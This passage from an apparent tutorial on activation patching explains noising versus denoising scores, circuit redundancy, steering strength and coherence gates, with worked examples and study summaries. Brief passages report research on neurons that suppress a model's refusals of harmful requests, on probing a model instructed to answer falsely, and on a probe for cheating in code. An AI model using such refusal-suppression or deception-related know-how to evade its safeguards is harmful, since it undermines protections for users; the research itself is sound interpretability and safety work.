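| Corrupted | Y(a′) | 0 |

Four quantities follow from these outputs:

- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′) = 4.0 − 0 = 4.0
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 2.0 − 0 = 2.0
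- Interaction: INT = NIE − PIE = 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5

A team that noises M will report that M carries an eighth of the total effect, while a team that denoises M will report half. Neither team is wrong, because the two methods measure different quantities. The difference between these quantities is the interaction.

The interaction also shows how M combines with the rest of the model. The *pure direct effect* (PDE) is the effect the rest of the model produces while M stays corrupted, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 3.5. M's 2.0 and this 3.5 add up to 5.5, but the clean output is only 4.0, so 1.5 of the effect M can produce overlaps with what the rest of the model can produce without it. In general, TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

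The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Pearl defined it with the input held at its baseline, which is the quantity called PIE above. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treated input. From here on, NIE has VanderWeele's meaning. The indirect effect in the "nurse" and "man" example is a PIE because the prompt stayed as "nurse" while one neuron took its value from "man". Readers can tell which quantity a paper reports as an "NIE" by checking which prompt the model was running on.

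The choice of definition matters most in Pearl's example of a drug that works only with aspirin. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is zero, but the natural indirect effect (NIE) equals the whole effect, because a patient who takes the drug doesn't recover if aspirin is withheld.

### Redundancy and dependence

Suppose that M and another component, N, both push the model towards "Mary", and that either alone can produce most of the effect. If we corrupt M in the clean run, N still pushes towards "Mary", so the output hardly falls. In the corrupted run, neither does, so restoring M raises the output a lot. Redundancy thus gives a low NIE, a high PIE and a negative interaction, as in the worked example.

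Dependence gives the opposite pattern. If M's output is useless without N's, corrupting M in the clean run ruins the answer, but restoring M alone in the corrupted run has no effect because N is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the previous case as an OR gate and this one as an AND gate. The table shows the scores when M and N are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

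| How M and N combine | NIE of M | PIE of M | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = M or N (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Y = M and N (both must be present) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = M + N (their effects add) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. A component can carry relevant information even if restoring it leaves the output unchanged. In the AND gate, for example, M carries half the information, but restoring M alone doesn't change the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, is therefore wrong to say that if a patch into the other run leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere.

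A high PIE for a late component is evidence that the effect passes through it, but reveals little about how much of the computation happens there. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron is sufficient to bring back the right answer, but restoring the head is not. The neuron's stored value comes from a clean run, so it already includes the result of the head's copying.

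### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

The best-known redundancy in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues' study, which found a circuit of 26 attention heads that completes most of the task in three steps. *Duplicate-token*, *induction* and *previous-token* heads together detect that "John" occurs twice and where. *S-inhibition* heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to direct the next group's attention away from the repeated name. *Name movers* then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two *negative name movers* make the right answer less likely.

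To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three with averages over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to break. Searching again with these outputs replaced, they found heads that had previously seemed unimportant but now wrote the answer. They labelled the eight strongest *backup name movers*, although only four closely resemble the originals. They suggest that the backups may result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

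Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. When they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers did about as well, so this test can't reveal missing redundant parts. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. Removing random sets of heads revealed little difference, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, though later researchers often treat it as the closest thing to a known answer in a real language model.

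Another experiment supports the proposed roles. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should produce more wrong answers. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding one about John instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

### Why the two scores come apart in transformers

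*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that these interactions can affect any patching experiment on a transformer. The residual stream carries the results of earlier layers past each component, and other heads in the same layer also add to it, so every component has a bypass. Patching changes the component's contribution but not the bypass. Later layers then process the sum of the two, usually nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

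They also give a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in the bypass, both of them vectors. Let Ψ(z) be the output measure as a function of the residual stream z just after M has written to it. Then:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures Ψ's curvature, and H̄ is its average over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the difference between the prompts leaves M or the bypass unchanged, or if the rest of the network is affine over that region. The right-hand side is only an upper bound, so distant prompts can produce a large interaction but do not always do so.

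Some of the curvature can come from the output measure. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the logit difference is −2 on the corrupted prompt, M adds 2 to it, and the bypass adds 4. The clean logit difference is then 4, and the NIE and PIE are both 2 in logits. Restoring M in the corrupted run raises the probability of the right answer from 12% to 50%, while corrupting M in the clean run lowers it from 98% to 88%. Measured in probabilities, the PIE is therefore 38 percentage points and the NIE is 10, although the two contributions add in logits.

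To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They then computed the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. The table gives some of the results. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

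| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

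The two lists agree when the prompts are nearly identical, for example when a single word changes from singular to plural. They agree less as the prompts become more different, as we would expect from the bound. A low rank correlation doesn't by itself show that the important heads change rank, because it gives heads with almost no effect as much weight as the important ones, and the order of near-zero scores is mostly noise.

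Researchers sometimes test patching methods on transformers that a program called Tracr has compiled from explicit code, because they then know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models, so a method could pass the tests on all 99 and still fail on a model that learned from text.

### What each ranking misses

The important heads in the indirect-object circuit change rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, using three new names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows nine heads from the circuit. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, and the head with the highest score has rank 1.

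| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
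| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 is a real instance of the pattern in the worked example. Restoring it in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by almost 2.6, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers it by only 0.3. L9H6, a name mover, is a more extreme case, because by itself it pushes the model towards the right name, yet corrupting it in the clean run *improves* the answer. Keeping only the 26 heads with the highest NIE would discard L9H6, along with L9H0, one of the four backups that most resemble the name movers.

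Switching to PIE creates different errors. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 does by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted prompt, which has no repeated name for these heads to detect. The prompt doesn't contain "Mary" either, so the later heads would have no right answer to copy even with the clean signal restored.

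These are averages, and the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the average PIE, so a score from a few prompts could easily have the wrong sign.

A head's interaction (INT) describes how it combines with the rest of the model as a whole, so it cannot identify which component the head backs up. To test whether negative interactions indicate backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all three name movers and measured the backups again. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have negative interactions and resemble name movers, but their NIEs changed by less than 0.02. The NIE of L10H2, whose interaction is only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2, which has almost no interaction, went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Wang and colleagues had selected their backups by direct effect on the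 logits, excluding influence through other heads, which may be why some of them fail this test.

### Patching several components together

Researchers rarely stop at one component. They take the highest-scoring ones, call them a circuit and patch them as a group. For two components A and B, the effect of noising both at once is:

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + the *cross-interaction* of A and B

A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as with backups. A negative one means that each matters less, as when B merely passes on what it receives from A. (These signs are the reverse of those for INT, where redundancy is negative.)

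Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated feedforward networks in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Ablating the one in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Each network partly compensated when the other was ablated, so testing them one at a time understated their joint importance.

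With more components, every group of two or more can add its own interaction term, so the individual scores may not predict the effect of the whole set. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, which is too many to measure.

Corrupting more heads can, oddly, have a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The same reversal occurred on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. While the circuit works, the other 118 heads help, and corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. The reversal occurs because, once the circuit is corrupted, those heads push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

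The standard test of a proposed circuit corrupts every component outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Because this noises a very large group of components at once, the score depends on the interactions among them as well as on the quality of the circuit.

### The corrupted prompt decides what the score measures

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces where the model processes the landmark, translating the prompt into Italian traces where it processes the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces where it selects which fact about the landmark to retrieve. A component that recognises questions about places would score near zero when only the landmark changes, because both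 prompts ask about a place.

The choice of corrupted prompt can also hide part of a known circuit. Suppose the corrupted prompt in the indirect-object task swaps "Mary" and "John" throughout. One name still occurs twice, in the same positions as before, so heads that signal only *where* the repeat occurs should give the same output on both prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that with this swap, the interaction nearly vanishes and the two rankings almost match. But all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which had been second.

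*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different corruption methods and output measures can lead to different conclusions. It recommended symmetric token replacement, such as swapping one name for another, but patched only clean activations into corrupted runs. With similar prompts, NIE and PIE agree better and the patched run stays closer to ordinary text, but the experiment answers a narrower question. If the two scores agree, the interaction is small for that pair of prompts, but the list of components may still be incomplete.

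Different ways of corrupting the input can reveal similar mechanisms. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways while tracing how ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, detects repeated segments. The choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. A team can check whether the mechanism it found depends on the corruption by repeating the analysis with a second kind of corrupted prompt.

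*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the corrupted input as a large part of the task's definition. It fixes a corrupted input for each example so that it tests all methods on the same question. A team that reports a mediation score should likewise publish its prompt pairs.

### When to trust a low or high score

Computing both scores takes only one more patched run than computing one, because both use the same two unpatched runs. Together, the scores are much more informative than either one alone.

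| NIE | PIE | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High and similar | M's contribution adds to that of the rest of the model | Test whether the effect is specific to the variable that M is supposed to carry |
| Low | High | Other components can replace M | Noise M together with the suspected backups |
| High | Low | M works only in combination with other components | Restore M together with them |
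| Low | Low | M carries little of this effect, or it both needs partners and has backups | Patch groups of components, and try another corrupted prompt |
| Opposite signs | Opposite signs | The direction of M's influence depends on the rest of the model | Report both scores and do not average them |

The fourth row is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the output is 1 if M and N are both present, or if P is present. Noising M has no effect because P is still there, and denoising M has no effect because N is missing. Both scores are zero, even though M and N together would produce the output without P. More generally, overdetermined effects make null results hard to interpret.

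A small score can also hide a large contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed contribution. If that were typical, a component with a true contribution of 1.0 would show an NIE of about 0.3. A team that sets a high threshold to keep its circuit small may therefore discard the components for which later ones compensate most. Compensation can be more complete than this, as it is for the name movers.

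A high score is safer evidence, because something in the patched activation changed the output. But it doesn't prove that the named variable was responsible, and patching a subspace can even produce an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Even a well-founded high score applies only to the prompt pairs the team tested. If NIE and PIE differ greatly on those pairs, the component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so we should expect it to change on other prompts.

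### Choosing heads to steer

If mediation scores reflect what a model uses, they should be a better guide than probes to where to intervene. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* by steering behaviours that don't depend on any single token in the response. Their three tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests, be less flattering about poems, and answer in verse.

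For each task they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that differ at one point, such as instructions to plant a flower or to plant a bomb, and recorded the model's response to each. They then ran the original prompt with one attention head patched from the contrasting prompt, and scored the head as follows:

log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

Both probabilities come from the patched run. The formula does not subtract the value without the patch, but that value is the same for every head, so the ranking is unaffected. Because the original prompt stays in place as the baseline, this is a ranking by PIE. That seems right for steering, which also adds something to a run that would otherwise lack the behaviour. However, the ranking will tend to miss heads that work only in combination.

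They compared this ranking with a random choice of heads and with a probe-based ranking, which orders heads by how well their activations predict which kind of response the model is reading. They then steered the chosen heads in three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it top marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent.

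Averaged over all steering strengths and numbers of heads, the success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by patching, 0.34 for heads chosen by probes and 0.27 for random heads. *Attribution patching*, a faster method that estimates the effects of all heads from gradients, also reached 0.40. Setting each head to zero and ranking by the result gave 0.26, no better than random heads. The table breaks these figures down by steering method, using simple averages of the published results for each model and task.

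| Steering method | Patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between the head's mean activations on the two kinds of prompt | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwrite the head with a multiple of its mean on contrasting prompts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Train an edit that produces the contrasting response | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Most of patching's advantage over probes comes from the first steering method. With the other two methods, their scores are nearly equal. Across the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, patching beat probes in 18, tied in 3 and lost in 6. Patching's largest loss was on verse in Qwen 14B with the second method, where probes reached 0.45 and patching 0.20.

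Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that the overall advantage is highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats 3,240 settings as separate pairs. These settings reuse the same three models and the same 50 prompts per task, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The probes also read activations only at the final token, whereas the patching score uses the probability of the entire response, so some of the gain may come from this richer signal rather than from the interventions.

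Steering success is also an indirect test of mediation. In the poem task, steering a random 3% of the heads succeeded every time on the prompts used to build the vectors. In some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones, although it sometimes made the responses less fluent or relevant. If steering almost any set of heads works, success with a particular set is weak evidence that the prompt's own effect passes through it.

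## When the intervention breaks the output

Ablation and steering sometimes change the measured rate of a behaviour by making the model's output incoherent. Suppose a team removes a component from a model that usually flatters its users, and the model then repeats one word until it reaches the token limit. A scorer that looks for flattery finds none, so the team concludes that the component produces flattery. However, equally severe damage anywhere in the model could have given the same score. Broken output confounds the result much as an unreadable input does, except that the experimenter's intervention causes it.

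### How a broken answer gets a score

The table lists four common failures, with invented examples.

| Failure | Example | What the scorer may record |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "the the the the" | No refusal phrase, so the model complied |
| Wrong format | "Twelve, I think" where the scorer expects "12" | A wrong answer |
| Truncation | The answer hits the length limit before its conclusion | No recommendation |
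| Parser error | "Absolutely not" | Agreement, because the answer contains "absolutely" |

The direction of the error depends on what the scorer is meant to detect. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, warns that a safety judge will score malformed text as unsafe even though the model has not complied with anything. A flattery scorer would score the same text as not flattering.

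In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) looked for a single neuron that would make a model sort a list in descending order when the prompt asked for ascending order. On lists that did not begin with their largest number, perturbing neurons reversed the order about 3% of the time but scrambled it up to 62% of the time. Checking only whether the list was still ascending would have made these neurons appear to control the direction of sorting. Liu concluded that he had found no such neuron.

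Truncation is easy to overlook because the text looks normal up to the point where it stops. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that strong steering towards compassion with one of its three methods lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. A 500-token limit would rarely affect the shorter answers, but it would cut the longer ones in half.

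Parser errors can also hide a real effect. Liu found a neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply two numbers when the prompt asks for their sum. When he added worked multiplications to the prompt, the neuron's score fell. Reading the outputs showed that the model was still multiplying on all 12 prompts, but it now wrote explanations and repeated the examples, which the strict scorer rejected. Teams should check their parsers by hand on outputs from both the intervened model and the ordinary one.

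Even fluent text may lack the behaviour that the scorer infers from it. Liu studied six neurons that could stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing harmful requests while its text stayed coherent, but only three of them led to answers with usable harmful content. Non-refusal and compliance therefore need separate scores.

### One hundred outputs

Suppose a behaviour appears in 60 of 100 outputs before an ablation, and all 100 are readable. After the ablation, 30 outputs show the behaviour, 40 do not, and 30 are garbled. The result depends on how the team treats the garbled outputs.

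| Treatment of the 30 garbled outputs | Rate after ablation | Change from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as absent | 30/100 = 30% | −30 points |
| Drop them | 30/70 = 43% | −17 points |
| Count them as present | 60/100 = 60% | 0 points |

The first and last rows are bounds. If the ablation had left the text readable, the behaviour would have appeared in 30% to 60% of outputs, so the ablation may have had no effect on the behaviour. These bounds don't include sampling error, which adds about 9 or 10 percentage points in either direction with 100 outputs.

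If a share *p* of outputs shows the behaviour and a share *f* is garbled, the behaviour's rate lies between *p* and *p* + *f*. When both arms of an experiment contain garbled outputs, the range of possible differences between the arms is as wide as the sum of their garbled shares. If 5% of outputs are garbled in each arm, that range is 10 percentage points wide.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that worst-case bounds like these often include zero. The statistician William Cochran tried them on missing survey data in 1953 but gave them up as too conservative. They are still worth computing because they sometimes exclude zero, which shows whether the effect is positive or negative.

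In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreeing with its users. On topics where the model normally agreed with whichever side the user took, agreement fell from about 93% to 9% at a steering strength of 2. More than 88% of responses were still valid at that strength. Even if every invalid response had been an agreement, the rate would have been at most 21%, so invalid responses cannot explain the drop. At a strength of 4, fewer than 68% of responses were valid, so the range of possible agreement rates would be more than 32 points wide.

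Another option is to treat a garbled output as a failure of the intervention. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts an ablation as successful only if the behaviour is absent and the text is coherent. By this rule, 40 of the 100 outputs succeed after the ablation, but 40 also met both conditions before it, so the score shows no improvement. This score is suitable for judging whether an ablation is a useful tool, but it doesn't show whether the component mediates the behaviour, since the garbling may have hidden a real effect.

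### Why dropping the garbled outputs creates a new problem

A *coherence gate* is a rule that admits only readable outputs to the analysis. It prevents a scorer from mistaking garbled text for a change in behaviour, but it also selects outputs by a property that the intervention affects. In the example, the 60% rate before ablation covers all 100 prompts, while the 43% rate afterwards covers only the 70 whose outputs passed the gate. A fair comparison needs the earlier rate on those same 70 prompts, and that rate depends on which outputs the ablation garbled.

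| Garbled outputs that had shown the behaviour | Rate among the other 70 before ablation | Rate among them afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 30/70 = 43% | 43% | 0 points |
| 18 of 30 | 42/70 = 60% | 43% | −17 points |
| None | 60/70 = 86% | 43% | −43 points |

The 17-point drop is correct only if the ablation garbled outputs with and without the behaviour at the same rate. The rates probably differed. Ablating a direction removes more from the activations when the direction is more active, so it may do the most damage on the prompts that produce the behaviour. Long answers can also break down in more places than one-line refusals.

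Medical statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*. A trial might measure patients' quality of life after a year, but only survivors have a quality of life to measure. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) explains that when the treatment affects survival, the survivors in one arm aren't comparable to those in the other. The effect among patients who would survive under either treatment is well defined, but *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that randomization alone can't identify it.

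With a language model, the team can keep only the prompts that pass in both conditions, as with comprehension checks, and then see which row of the table applies. If the model samples its answers, the same prompt may give readable text in one sample and garbled text in another, so the team should draw several samples or always take the most probable token. To learn about the 30 prompts it drops, the team needs a gentler intervention that doesn't garble their outputs.

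### What to report alongside the result

A gated result is much easier to judge if the team also reports:

- the share of failed outputs in every arm, including the arm without an intervention
- the bounds with failed outputs counted as absent and as present
- the behaviour and failure rates at several strengths, from zero to the point where the text collapses
- performance on unrelated tasks, including at least one that requires long answers
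- the same measures under random interventions of matched strength

The report should also state the gate's rules in full, as *Compositional Unalignment* does. A response fails if it has fewer than 15 characters, if more than 12% of its letters are outside the Latin script, or if it is mainly punctuation or filler. It also fails for looping, for instance if one word appears five times in a row or if fewer than 35% of the words are distinct in a response of at least 12 words. These rules are easy to reproduce, but they would reject "I can't." as too short and any answer in Hindi as malformed, so a team studying refusals or translation would need different ones.

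A language model that judges coherence can introduce similar errors. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) rescored 960 responses for coherence with a corrected prompt. The new prompt limits the judgment to the language and states that a refusal is not automatically incoherent. Without that instruction, a coherence gate might discard refusals and leave mostly compliant answers, making it appear that the intervention had removed refusal.

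Passing the gate doesn't show that an effect is specific to the chosen direction. In one version of the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5-7B, *Compositional Unalignment* intervened along a direction computed from the difference between two sets of activations, which lowered the safety score by 13.7 points. A random direction lowered it by 11.6 points, even though 96% of the responses passed the gate. In another version, the random direction lowered the score by 10.1 points and the computed one by only 1.7. Without the random comparison, both versions might have seemed to show at least some specific effect.

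### Steering strength and fluency

Output failure usually grows with the strength of the intervention. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for steering vectors in three models of about 3 billion parameters. The steering vector for each of 100 concepts was the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. A language model scored the answers for how strongly the concept appeared, fluency and instruction-following. The table combines fluency and instruction-following into one quality score, their harmonic mean. The concept and quality scores both run from 0 to 2.

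| Strength | Pythia: concept | Pythia: quality | Qwen2.5: concept | Qwen2.5: quality | SmolLM3: concept | SmolLM3: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

In Pythia, the concept score keeps rising after the text has become incoherent because, as Castillo and colleagues explain, the judge still detects words related to the concept. In SmolLM3, the score rises and then falls back to its starting level, because by then almost nothing readable remains. A team that tested only strength 6 would wrongly conclude that steering works very well in Pythia and not at all in SmolLM3.

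*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently choose steering strength by ad hoc tuning. If they choose the strength with the highest behaviour score, the text may already be broken at that strength, as it would be with Pythia.

The quality scores are uncertain. Human raters gave exactly the same fluency rating as the judge on 42% of 150 answers, while two humans agreed with each other 59% of the time. This uncertainty would matter when comparing similar intervention strengths, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 1.44 to 0.03.

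Other ways of controlling a model damage the output much less. When Castillo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 to include the concept, the concept score reached 1.19 with a quality score of 1.70. They also trained a model with a separate input channel for steering. As they increased the steering strength, its concept score rose from 0.37 to 1.31, while quality fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting.

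The same nominal intervention strength can be mild in one model and destructive in another. Liu suggests measuring strength by the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream. He added the output directions of random neurons to eight models and recorded when the text degenerated. In seven of them, the text degenerated on average when the vector was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector 0.31 times as long was enough.

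For the neuron that turns addition into multiplication, the answers switched once the vector was about 0.3 times as long as the residual stream, and began to break down at about 1.1 times. The experiment gives clean evidence about arithmetic only between these points. Another neuron seemed only to break the output at a fixed strength, but Liu found a clean range for it when he tried lower strengths.

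Liu also tried to predict which of 15 other neurons would have a clean range. He was right about 11, but he would have been right about 10 by guessing "yes" every time. So a team still has to measure the curve for its own model and direction.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal the damage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous". For five of the six, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the models' free-form text was already incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, did not track coherence reliably either. Scores on an instruction-following test fell, but only at larger strengths.

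A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so it may not reveal that an intervention has made the model's text incoherent. The unrelated tasks should therefore include some with answers as long as those in the main experiment.

Researchers can also make steering less destructive. Izawa and colleagues obtained the target personas with much less loss of coherence when they steered three attention heads instead of the residual stream. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered activation to its original length, among other safeguards. These methods leave fewer outputs for a gate to discard, but they also change the intervention, so a random comparison needs the same safeguards.

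### A truth probe and its features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a coherence gate to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly, then asked it to judge factual statements as True or False. An existing probe could detect from the model's layer 20 activations whether a statement was actually true.

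They split the probe into the features of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector *h* as a sum of fixed directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by a number *f*ᵢ that says how active the feature is:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

This autoencoder has 16,384 features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well on several common tests. So although the features are a convenient way to divide up the activations, they may not match the units the model computes in.

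Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features first by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and then by how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. They measured sensitivity using the gradient of the logit difference ("True" minus "False"). Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

They then ablated three sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. The *shared* set contained features near the top of both rankings. The *probe-only* set contained features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's answer, and the *random* set came from the remaining features. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for the random features.

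The 27% comes from a set of 54 features. The table shows results for sets of 16, averaged over five random seeds. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Ablated features | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
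| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. One reason is that alignment ignores how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the flip rate rose to 17.6%, nearly the 18.1% from removing the probe's whole direction. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%, a smaller gap but in the same direction.

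They also applied their method to a probe for cheating in code, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Ablating 50 features chosen by alignment and activity flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the model's actual activations. The ablations therefore revealed little about what the original probe relies on.

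### What the gate could not detect

Every output in every condition of the truth experiment passed the coherence gate, so there were no discarded outputs to cause a selection problem, and the upper and lower bounds are equal. But the gate checked only that the model's next token was "True" or "False", so it could not detect whether the model would have written nonsense afterwards.

The second check measured how much ablation changed the model's next-token distribution, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.11 for the shared features, 0.05 for the probe's top 16, and almost zero for the random features. Tiwari and colleagues take the 0.11 as evidence that the ablation did not cause wholesale disruption, which seems right. However, the next token is also the answer, so this check can't distinguish a change in the model's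 judgement of truth from a general push towards "False".

The low divergence for the random features also shows that these features were a weak comparison. Most features are inactive on any given statement, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing, so the random sets matched the shared sets in number but not in strength. The comparison with the probe's top 16 features is more convincing, because subtracting them removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length, against 5.7% for the shared features, yet flipped fewer answers.

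A *response bias* could explain much of the result. Suppose ablating the shared features lowers the logit difference by 1 on every statement, true or false. An answer of "True" with a difference of 0.6 would flip to "False", while one with a difference of 3 would not change. Every output would still be a valid token, and every flip would be from "True" to "False".

The observed flips look much like this. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign that the features have a causal role. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, so far more answers could flip to "False". If the ablation had flipped both kinds of answer at the same rate, we would expect about 80 flips to "False" and 10 to "True". It actually flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of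 the "False" ones, a real difference but a much smaller one than the ratio of 86 to 4.

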